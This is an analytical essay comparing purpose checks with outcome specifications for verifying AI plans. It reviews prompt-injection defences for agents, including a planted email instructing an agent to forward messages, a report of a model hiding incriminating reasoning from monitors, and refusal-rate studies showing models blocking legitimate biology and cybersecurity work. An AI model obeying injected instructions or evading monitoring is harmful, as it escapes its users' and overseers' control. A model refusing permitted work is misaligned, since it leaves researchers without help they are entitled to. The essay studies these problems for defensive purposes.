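In some ways a verifier has an easier task than the observer in the paper, because it only has to predict harm. That observer has the person's complete policy, which would already settle what the customer does with every parcel. If that policy is to make medicine, the incompetent poisoner is as safe to supply as the manufacturer. But a real verifier has only an order form and perhaps a few past orders. It needs to know the purpose because it has to predict behaviour it has never observed, and the rival explanations disagree about that behaviour.

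### What the extra assumptions cost

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will suffice. But somebody has to choose the assumptions. The paper cites evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

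Other researchers assume a particular kind of imperfect planning and collect more varied data. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. They show that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, after seeing the same agent act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The compound at the loading bay is such a change of environment. A verifier may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that a learned reward can still carry over to new environments if the differences between the observed ones meet a mathematical condition.

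These methods use an agent's mistakes to infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. An agent that picks its second-best option 4 times in 10 probably cares little about the difference, while one that picks it once in a thousand cares a lot. If an agent never picks it, its choices show only which option it prefers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the goal, or more erratic than the method assumes, but excludes one who always chooses the best action. This is awkward for a verifier because a very capable AI planner may come close to always choosing the best action.

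The observer must also estimate how rational the agent is. In small simulated worlds, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that slightly underestimating the agent's rationality was better than overestimating it. If the whole model of how the agent makes decisions is wrong, the calculation still produces a definite reward, but that reward may not be the agent's real one, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025).

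Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a cooperative version, in which a person and an AI system share a reward that only the person knows. The best strategy is then for the person to teach and the AI system to learn. This suits a manufacturer who wants the laboratory to understand the order. A poisoner wants to hide the order's purpose, and an observer cannot infer it if the poisoner orders exactly as a manufacturer would.

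Asking the AI system about its own aims is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. However, these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

### A purpose check that can only refuse

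How much an error about purpose matters depends on how the verifier uses the purpose check. The comparison that follows is an inference from how the proposals work. In the safest arrangement, a plan must pass the outcome specification and then the purpose check. Every approved plan then has a valid proof that it meets ARIA's limit of 1 in 10,000, even if the purpose check is worthless.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* builds this arrangement into its rules for AI agents. An organisation's root policy sets limits that nothing else may override, and its operational policy sets the everyday rules. An action must be permitted by both. The operational policy may forbid more actions or require more evidence, but it may not remove or reinterpret anything in the root policy. If engineers put the outcome specification in the root policy and the purpose check in the operational policy, a mistake about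 purpose cannot let through a plan that the outcome specification forbids.

A bad purpose check can push the risk above the limit if the world model assigns probabilities to what customers do. The limit then applies to an average over customers, and the check can change which customers are in that average. Suppose one order in 100,000 comes from a poisoner who succeeds nine times in ten, and all other orders are harmless. The risk per order is 9 in a million, below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so every order passes. Now suppose the purpose check refuses 99 of every 100 honest customers but accepts every poisoner. Only about 1,000 honest orders then get through for each poisoner's order, so the risk per accepted order rises to about 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit.

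The check hasn't caused any extra poisonings, because it only removed honest orders. But anyone who reads the guarantee as a promise about accepted orders would be wrong. A specification that must hold for everything a customer might do avoids this problem, because its proof doesn't depend on the mix of customers.

Refusals can also do harm. If the purpose check wrongly blocks the plan to seal the leaking solvent drum, the technician's risk stays at 50 in 100,000 instead of falling to 12. ARIA's formula doesn't include this harm.

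### A purpose check that can waive a refusal

A purpose check that can only refuse doesn't help the honest manufacturer, whose order the outcome specification has already blocked. To allow that order, the check must be able to overrule a refusal, which makes its errors much more serious.

Suppose the limit is 1 harm per 10,000 plans, and the verifier has refused 100 plans, 2 of which would do harm. The purpose check clears all 98 harmless plans and 5 per cent of harmful ones. On average, 0.1 harmful plans get through along with the 98 harmless ones, which is about 1 harm per 1,000 cleared plans, or ten times the limit. If the people requesting the harmful plans learn how to pass the check, both plans get through, and the rate rises to 1 in 50, or 200 times the limit.

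In general, the share of waived plans that do harm is

hm / (hm + (1 − h)c)

where h is the share of refused plans that are harmful, m is the share of harmful plans that the check wrongly clears, and c is the share of harmless plans that it clears. The verifier has already picked out the riskiest plans, so h is large, and even a small m does a lot of damage. With 2 harmful plans in every 100, and all the harmless ones cleared, m would have to be below about 1 in 200 to meet the limit. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to test the check on about 600 harmful plans without a single miss. The result would apply only to requesters who behave like those in the test.

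A defender of waivers could instead point to the total harm. Suppose the 100 refusals came from 10,000 plans. Each of the other 9,900 is allowed a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, so together they could already cause 0.99 harms on average. The waivers add only 0.1, which a regulator might accept to let 98 legitimate orders through. But once the harmful requesters adapt, the waivers add 2 harms, and the possible total roughly triples, from 0.99 to 2.99.

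Engineers could also put the check's error rate into the world model, so that the verifier recalculates the risk for each customer who passes. In the earlier example, one order in 1,000 came from a poisoner and the average risk was 0.00095. About 0.00005 of that came from theft or accidents after honest orders, which a purpose check can't remove. If the check clears every honest customer and misses 5 per cent of poisoners, those poisoners add about 0.000045. The total risk for cleared customers is about 0.000095, just under the limit. If the check misses 6 per cent, the poisoners add about 0.000054 and the total is just over the limit.

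This is better than overruling the verifier, because the calculation includes the chance of a mistake. It also shows that a fallible purpose check can be good enough when harmful requests are rare. But the guarantee depends on an error rate measured on past customers. If poisoners learn to pass the check, the risk returns to 0.00095 while the verifier's estimate stays at 0.000095.

### A specification written from a declared purpose

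A verifier can also use a declared purpose without deciding whether it is true. The declaration determines a narrower outcome specification, and a program checks the plan against that specification.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Conseca. It protects agents that handle files and email against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model writes a policy for that task, with a reason for each rule. An ordinary program then checks every action the agent proposes against the policy. The model that writes the policy sees the user's request and information the developers trust, such as file names, but not the contents of incoming email, so an attacker can't change the rules by sending the user a message.

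In one example, the user asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The policy lets the agent send email only from the user's account, only to company addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it. The agent could have permission to delete email later if the user asked it to clear out old newsletters.

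Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks they wrote, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Conseca failed some tasks because it refused steps they didn't strictly need, much as the planning definition of purpose rejects spare grams of compound.

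They also planted an email asking the agent to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This distinction between purposes is sensible, but 20 invented tasks are weak evidence of how often the policies would be right in ordinary use.

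The paper names two basic limits. First, a policy is only as good as the language model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. Second, the model can't see untrusted material, so it can't write a precise policy for a request such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email". Conseca also judges one action at a time, so it could allow an agent to send a thousand emails that are each harmless on their own, and the laboratory's batch limit has the same flaw.

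A later Google system deals with part of this. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that cover whole sequences of actions. If a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the agent must first look up the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender on the past week's list, and only in an amount that appears there. Across four models, agents under these policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents.

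The researchers also considered the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and checked whether each policy would permit any sequence of actions that achieved the attack. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another with longer tasks. This is a strong result for automatically written rules, but the remaining risk would far exceed ARIA's limit.

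Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien does not judge whether the user's request is benign or even what the user meant. If someone asks for a scam email, the policy will allow it, and blocking it is left to other safeguards. A narrow specification keeps the AI system to the user's request, but it doesn't protect anyone else from the user. In the laboratory, a poisoner who orders 120 grams for delivery to a warehouse would get a policy that allows exactly that delivery.

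The guarantee therefore depends on whether the narrower specification adds to the general limit on harm or replaces it. Suppose a customer declares that the compound is for making medicine, and the verifier then requires the laboratory to turn every gram into medicine before delivery. If the general limit still applies, a poisoner who lies about the purpose receives only medicine. But if the verifier drops the general limit because of the declaration and checks only the delivery address, the declaration acts as a waiver and carries the same risks.

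A program can sometimes detect whether a new policy is stricter or looser than the one it replaces. *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes an earlier system, Progent, which uses a solver (a program that settles logical questions automatically) to check whether the new policy permits anything the old one forbade. Progent can accept a stricter policy automatically, but a looser one needs separate approval.

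### A recorded purpose and a single permitted action

Even a good specification won't help if the AI system gains approval for one action and then performs another. *From Intent to Execution Grant* is mainly about this problem. Its method starts with a structured record of the request, including its purpose, scope, constraints and period of validity. The AI system must then propose one action with every relevant detail filled in. "Send a batch to the customer" is too vague, while "send these 40 grams to this address" could qualify.

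A checking program compares the action with the record, both policies and the required evidence. If the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, the program rejects the action. If everything matches, it produces a contract that lists the exact conditions of approval, and a separate component may then issue a permit called an execution grant. The permit works once and only for that action. An AI system with a permit to send the first batch to the manufacturer can't use it to send the second batch somewhere else.

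The researchers tested a small version for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permit at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the single-use rule works in their program, though they don't claim the program is ready for real use.

None of this shows that the recorded purpose was right. The program classes evidence as valid if it meets the stated requirements, but that evidence can still be false. If a poisoner writes "manufacture of medicine" in the purpose field and attaches a convincing forged licence, every later step can still work perfectly. The grant stops the plan from changing after approval, so it is more useful against an AI system that strays from its instructions than against a dishonest customer.

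### Does a learned idea of harm have the same weakness?

Supporters of purpose checks can reply that outcome specifications may also depend on judgements a machine has learned from examples, and that those judgements can be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties that are easy to state formally. At level 4, the top-level rules are written in logic, but they use neural networks to recognise things such as harm. Verifiers have a separate scale from 0 to 10, and the paper says strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier establishes a true upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

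A system could combine a level 9 verifier with a level 4 specification. The verifier might correctly prove that the probability of a harm network reporting harm is below 1 in 10,000, but whether the real probability of harm is that low depends on how accurate the network is. Outcome specifications therefore arguably share the weakness of purpose checks, because a harm network and a purpose check are both learned classifiers, and a proof can't correct the mistakes of either.

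The 2024 paper further supports this answer. It accepts that "harm" is vague in borderline cases. It also considers learning the specification from data about people's preferences, but warns that most data sources can't identify those preferences uniquely, even with unlimited data. It cites Armstrong and Mindermann, among others, as evidence that such methods are very sensitive to their assumptions. So the identification problem affects any specification that relies on inferring what people value, whether or not the specification mentions a plan's purpose.

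But errors in the purpose check can raise the risk of harm far more than errors in the harm network. Suppose the harm network misses 5 per cent of real harms, at random. If the probability of a reported harm is at most 1 in 10,000, the probability of a real one is at most about 1 in 9,500, which is only slightly higher. When a purpose check with the same error rate waived refusals in the earlier example, harm rose to ten times the limit. The increase was larger because the waivers applied to plans the verifier had already identified as dangerous, whereas the harm network's misses apply to an event that is already rare.

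People can also correct a harm network more easily. If the laboratory's model predicts that the technician will be unharmed and the technician falls ill, engineers have a new example to learn from, but they rarely find out for certain what a customer wanted. A customer's story doesn't change whether a gram of vapour is poisonous, although it can cause errors in a world model that uses the story to predict what happens next.

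This defence works only if the errors are random. A capable AI planner searching for plans that pass may find the cases the network misses, as Goodhart's law suggests. The proof would still be valid, but the real probability of harm could be anything up to 1. The harm network would then be no safer than a purpose check that poisoners have learned to pass.

Many outcome specifications can avoid relying on a learned idea of harm, which purpose checks mostly can't. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for every part. They can require that a car not hit anyone without defining what a pedestrian looks like to its cameras. For the laboratory, they can limit the amount of compound in the air without teaching a network to recognise injury.

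The paper also discusses conservative rules, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Engineers could also use a learned harm network conservatively, letting it reject plans that pass the hand-written limits but never approve plans that fail them. Its mistakes would then appear mainly as rejections of harmless plans.

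## False alarms on dual-use science

A cautious verifier makes most of its mistakes by rejecting harmless plans. When harmful plans are rare, even a very accurate verifier rejects many harmless ones.

Suppose laboratories submit 1,000,000 plans, 10 of which would do harm, and a check gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time on harmful and harmless plans alike. On average, it catches 9.9 of the harmful plans. It also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 10,000 plans, so only about one flagged plan in a thousand is dangerous. If a person spent 15 minutes on each flagged plan, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, or about 250 hours for every harmful plan found.

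In general, the share of flagged plans that are harmful is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all plans that are harmful, t is the share of harmful plans that the check catches, and f is the share of harmless plans that it flags. Raising t from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes the result. For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

The arithmetic is the same for purpose checks and outcome checks. A purpose check gives a false alarm when it classifies a manufacturer as a poisoner. An outcome check gives one when its rule is stricter than safety requires, or when its world model includes an accident that can't happen. A proof doesn't prevent these false alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include too many possible effects rather than too few where feasible, which makes missed harms less likely but false alarms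 more likely.

The two checks need different remedies for false alarms. An outcome check rejects the same harmless plan every time, so engineers can find the cause and fix it. They might test the container seals and remove large leaks from the model, or change the plan so that the laboratory delivers finished medicine. A purpose check improves when it uses evidence that an honest customer can easily supply and a poisoner can't, such as a licence that the verifier confirms with the issuing office. Asking for a longer written explanation helps much less, because both can write one.

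Either check also raises fewer false alarms if it examines only the riskier plans. If all 10 harmful plans were among 20,000 that involve toxic compounds, the same 1 per cent error rate would produce about 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. But this works only if a poisoner can't disguise a plan as one of the 980,000 unchecked plans.

### What a genetic sequence could be used for

The DNA-screening verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe has to reject sequences that could be used for harm and accept those that could benefit human health. Its verdict depends on what somebody could do with a sequence, given some amount of skill, equipment and time, rather than on the end state or the customer's purpose. It would have to reject a sequence that could be used for harm even if the customer burned the DNA on arrival, which would make the end state harmless. The verdict would also be the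 same whether a vaccine researcher or a poisoner ordered the sequence.

This makes it a judgement of potential, like the chemistry laboratory's distance rule, and people have to decide whose abilities the verifier should assume. If it assumes an expert with a well-equipped laboratory, many ordinary sequences will fail. If it assumes an untrained person working at home, hardly any will. Dalrymple and colleagues use similar language when they suggest that an AI system should never take an action that "may plausibly" cause harm to a human. The number of false alarms depends in large part on how plausible the harm has to be.

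The two halves of the rule also conflict. Suppose that out of 1,000 sequences, 900 could only do good, 20 could only do harm, and 80 could do either. The rule requires the verifier both to reject those 80 and to accept them. If it rejects them, researchers lose 80 useful sequences, but if it accepts them, the company makes 80 sequences that somebody could misuse. Better knowledge of biology might reclassify a few sequences, but it wouldn't settle which half of the rule should take priority.

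Companies that sell synthetic DNA deal with this by checking the customer as well as the sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommended the same combination in its 2023 screening guidance. Under that guidance, if a sequence raises concern, the company should find out who will use it and whether they have a legitimate reason before deciding whether to fill the order.

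In May 2025 a US presidential order called for officials to revise or replace a 2024 framework that made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen orders. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for sequence screening and customer verification. It also proposed a way for companies to share data about suspicious customers, which would help catch someone who splits an order between two suppliers.

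The customer check works as a waiver here, since it can release an order that the sequence check has stopped, and this greatly reduces false alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n times, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² times. Suppose the sequence check and the customer check are each right 99 per cent of the time, and the company refuses an order only if both raise concern. Out of a million orders, it would wrongly refuse about 100, instead of 10,000 with the sequence check alone.

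The drawback is that a harmful order now has to get past only one of the two checks. With 10 harmful orders, the expected number that get through rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both may well wrongly flag a researcher who works on an unusual organism at a little-known institute.

### Judging the answer instead of the person asking

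AI companies face the same choice when they decide which questions a chatbot should answer. OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent from the request, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company moved to judging the model's answer.

They argue that the older method works especially badly for dual-use subjects. A general answer to a biology question may be harmless while a detailed one is dangerous, but a model that can only comply or refuse has to treat both the same way. It can also give different answers to two requests for identical information because one sounds more sinister.

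The new training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practises on more prompts and earns a reward for each reply:

r = h × s

Here s measures how well the reply follows OpenAI's written safety policy, and h measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1. A very helpful reply that seriously breaks the policy gets a reward of 0. To use invented scores, a bare refusal with an s of 1 and an h of 0.1 gets 0.1, while an equally safe general answer with an h of 0.6 gets 0.6. A needless refusal therefore lowers the model's reward.

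OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The model used to consider whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. It now considers whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier, which is another judgement of potential, so an innocent-looking request no longer makes a dangerous answer acceptable. Intent still counts in one case, when a user plainly says that they want to hurt someone. The model should then refuse even general information that it could give to anyone else.

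The researchers tested this in a controlled experiment with two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3, which had the older training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new kind. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. Another model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, graded each reply as safe or unsafe, and scored the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

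In the controlled experiment, the version trained on outputs gave safe replies to dual-use prompts more often, and its safe replies were slightly more helpful. On benign prompts, it was about as safe as the other version and again slightly more helpful. Safety on dual-use prompts rose by 9 percentage points between the released models, but those models also differed in many other ways.

The researchers ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled experiment, the new training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they found the new version's reply more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old version's 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They rated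 90 per cent of the new version's replies safe, against 87 per cent of the old version's.

This is good evidence that a model can become more useful on dual-use questions without becoming less safe, at least by these measures. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness scores, not how often each version refused a harmless request. A reply can score 3 out of 4 by offering good alternatives to what the user wanted, so the average could be high even if some chemists didn't get an answer.

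The researchers also left unsafe replies out of the helpfulness averages. If the older version answered some dual-use questions fully but unsafely, the two averages may cover somewhat different questions.

We can learn even less from the study about plans with many steps. The graders marked each reply on its own, so the results can't show whether someone could combine ten safe, general answers into a dangerous one, which is the same problem as with the three 40-gram batches. The results also can't show whether an AI agent could finish a legitimate experiment with partial answers. A person may be able to use a general answer and look up the rest, but an agent that needs a specific result for its next step may have to stop.

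Other researchers have also worked on judging outputs, though not always in a way that would reduce false alarms. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of such work, but its own method doesn't change which questions a model refuses. It aims to make the refusals more constructive, so a biologist whose harmless question is refused would get a better explanation without getting an answer.

### How often models refuse legitimate work

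In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on protein design, where researchers increasingly use AI systems to run a series of specialised programs. Their benign prompts covered 47 tasks on ordinary human proteins with no known security concern. They gave each model every prompt five times and counted both outright refusals and replies that avoided the task.

Overall, the models refused 20 per cent of these benign requests. Including partial or heavily hedged answers raises the figure to 38 per cent. Results varied greatly between models.

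| Developer | Model | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% |

The developers have since replaced several of these models. The researchers work for a company that uses AI in science, so they have an interest in the result. A low figure doesn't prove that a check is good, because a model that never refused anything would score zero.

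Anthropic's four models refused about 10 per cent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but about 84 per cent of benign requests to design an enzyme, even though the proteins were equally harmless in both cases. The refusals seem to depend on how directly an answer would help somebody make something, rather than on whether the thing itself is dangerous.

Outsiders can rarely tell what a refusal was based on. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in similar words. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that a filter was applying fixed rules, rather than a model reasoning about each case. But they could observe only the combined result of the model and any filters around it, so their figures don't measure a purpose check or an outcome check on its own.

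Refusals do more damage in long tasks because a single refusal can block every later step. If a model wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless steps at random, a ten-step project has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one refusal, and a hundred-step project has about a 63 per cent chance. At 20 per cent per step, the ten-step project would fail about nine times in ten. In practice, refusals cluster on particular topics, so some projects would run smoothly and others would be blocked at the start.

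*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US student cybersecurity competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent, counting as refusals any replies too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. These models were released in 2024, so the rates may be out of date.

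The models refused the most urgent work most often. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to read through activity logs. Defenders have to use the same words as attackers, and the models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2 per cent of other prompts.

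Declaring an honest purpose seemed to make refusals more likely. The refusal rate was 21.8 per cent when students said that they were defenders or had permission, and 11.6 per cent when they didn't. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request was sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also rephrased refused requests to leave it out. The rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop may have come from giving the models a second try, and the overall totals imply that only about 6 per cent of the conversations mentioned permission. The result is still a reason to be wary of purpose checks that rely on what people say. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so a model may learn to treat the claim as suspicious.

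Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should get better at understanding intent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar problem. They found that three leading models refused a request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the actions requested were identical. They argue that a model should judge the technical content of a request because attackers can hide their intent.

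Their framework has five criteria: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Security experts rated sample requests on these criteria and deliberately ignored the stated purpose.

The last question still brings in purpose, though. Linder and colleagues suggest that a request legitimate users rarely make is more likely to be malicious, so the framework uses how common a request is as evidence of its purpose. This makes false alarms more likely for people doing unusual but honest work, including a good deal of research. Linder and colleagues also accept that judging requests one at a time misses an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, and say that developers need other controls to catch it.

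None of these measurements isolates legitimate chemistry, the subject closest to the laboratory example.

### Complaints and corrections

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how a company can change its false-alarm rate after release. Anthropic announced the model in June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. It said it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so the rate among biologists could be much higher.

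In early July, users complained that the model was blocking elementary biology. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several complaints, including one from Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, who posted the model's apparent refusal to list unanswered questions in cancer research. Users saw a system notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad". Anthropic also acknowledged, in *Redeploying Fable 5*, that a new security filter was flagging harmless requests more often during routine programming.

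On 7 August Anthropic announced a correction to Fable 5's biology filter in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When the filter flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model instead. In Anthropic's own tests, the update reduced these handovers by about 85 per cent. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company had spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with outside experts, then retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful content.

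If all the handovers that disappeared were false alarms, the same proportional reduction would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the opening example to 1,500. About one flag in 150 would then be right, instead of one in 1,000, so most flags would still be wrong.

The correction mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model, so professional researchers gained less. Anthropic has separately offered some of them access through programmes for vetted users.

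The company defended the original settings by saying that misuse of biology could be catastrophic. This is reasonable if the harm is large enough. In the opening example, the check prevents 9.9 harms and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so it is worth having if preventing one harm matters more than avoiding about 1,000 false alarms. Preventing a pandemic easily does. The check is harder to justify if it stops work on a vaccine, or if the harmful user can get the same answer from another model.

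A company can also reduce false alarms by changing what it forbids. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic reported that its newest security safeguards blocked 60 per cent fewer harmless requests than before. This was partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. The filter may also have become more accurate, but the published figure doesn't separate the two effects.

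In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused benign requests in its standard tests. Two days later, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) described a laboratory question, written by an expert molecular biologist, that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all the openly available models tested answered it. A single question is almost no evidence of how often this happens. But the two reports can both be accurate, because a test made up mostly of everyday requests could easily miss a problem that mainly affects specialists.

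### Which check gives fewer false alarms?

OpenAI's controlled experiment is the closest of these studies to a fair comparison, and its results favour judging outputs. The results on benign prompts suggest that judging outputs leads to fewer needless refusals, though Yuan and colleagues didn't count them. Both versions also judged text, not effects in a world model. The security results are further evidence against trusting a declared purpose, but they don't show how a check would perform if it could confirm a customer's licence.

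The other figures come from comparisons in which more than one thing differed. Weidener and colleagues compared whole products, and Anthropic compared successive versions of its own safeguards under rules that had changed. None of this work compares a verifier that proves limits on a plan's effects with one that also examines the plan's purpose.

A fair test would give both checks the same plans and set them to catch the same share of harmful ones. Suppose instead that an outcome check catches 9 of 10 harmful plans and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones, while a purpose check catches an average of 9.9 and wrongly flags 10,000. The purpose check would raise 10,000 extra false alarms for each additional harmful plan it caught, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

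Engineers would also have to run the check on about 300,000 harmless plans with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000. A model that refused none of RefusalBench's 235 benign trials could still have a false-alarm rate above 1 per cent, or more than 10,000 false alarms per million harmless plans.

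## False declarations, and harm done without a harmful purpose

A purpose check can also approve harmful plans, which a count of false alarms doesn't include. This can happen because the declared purpose is a lie, or because no one has a harmful purpose but the plan does damage anyway. AI developers and a government institute reported several incidents of the second kind in 2026. No formal verifier was checking plans in any of them, so what a verifier would have needed to know can only be inferred from the published accounts.

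### What a free statement is worth

If writing "for medicine" on the order form gets an order for the toxic intermediate approved, manufacturers and poisoners will both write it, since they all want the laboratory to deliver it. If one order in 1,000 comes from a poisoner, the same will be true of orders marked "for medicine", so the declaration doesn't help the verifier tell poisoners from manufacturers.

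Evidence changes the odds only if poisoners and manufacturers produce it at different rates. If every manufacturer can show a confirmed licence and only one poisoner in 20 can, about one approved order in 20,000 comes from a poisoner.

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean a statement that costs nothing to make and nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender with private information and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In their model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver expects to do better when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

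This happens even with honest manufacturers. Suppose customers need anything from 0 to 120 grams, with every amount equally likely, and the laboratory wants to send each customer exactly what they need. Every customer would like 20 grams more than they need, in case of spills. If the laboratory believed the exact figures customers gave, a customer who needed 50 grams would ask for 70, and the laboratory would soon stop believing the figures.

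Customers can still report their needs honestly if they choose between only two words. Those who need less than 20 grams say "small", and the laboratory sends them 10 grams, the average need in that group. The others say "large" and get 70 grams. A customer who needs exactly 20 grams would like 40, which is 30 grams from either delivery, so nobody gains by using the wrong word.

If customers wanted only 5 grams extra, three words could work, for needs of up to 20 grams, 20 to 60, and 60 to 120. If they wanted 30 grams extra or more, nothing they said would help, and the laboratory might as well send everybody 60 grams. (The quantities are invented, but this is a standard version of the model.)

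Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. If both sides want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one side's gain is the other's loss, both do only as well as they would if the message were meaningless. A poisoner and a laboratory that wants to prevent poisonings are close to the second case. A declared purpose is therefore most informative when it comes from the customers the verifier has least reason to worry about.

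Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, and disclosure, in which they may stay silent but can't lie, as two ends of a range. A forged licence falls somewhere between them, because forging one is possible but takes money and effort. That deters only poisoners who don't think the compound is worth the money and effort, so the most determined are the least likely to be deterred.

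In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had falsely described their work to its Claude model as legitimate. A purpose check can refuse such a request only if it detects that the description is false. An outcome check has to establish whose computers the work will affect and whether the owners have agreed. That can also be hard, but the verifier can at least ask the owners.

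### Checking the person as well as the statement

AI companies now vet the people who ask to use their strongest cybersecurity tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many people who defend computer systems found that leading models often refused to help them. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for such users.

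OpenAI describes different tiers of access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several ordinary models for verified defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and stronger verification, and it allows riskier work, such as attacking a system whose owner has authorised the test. It also reduces refusals on Astra and adds specialised models, one of which needs its own approval.

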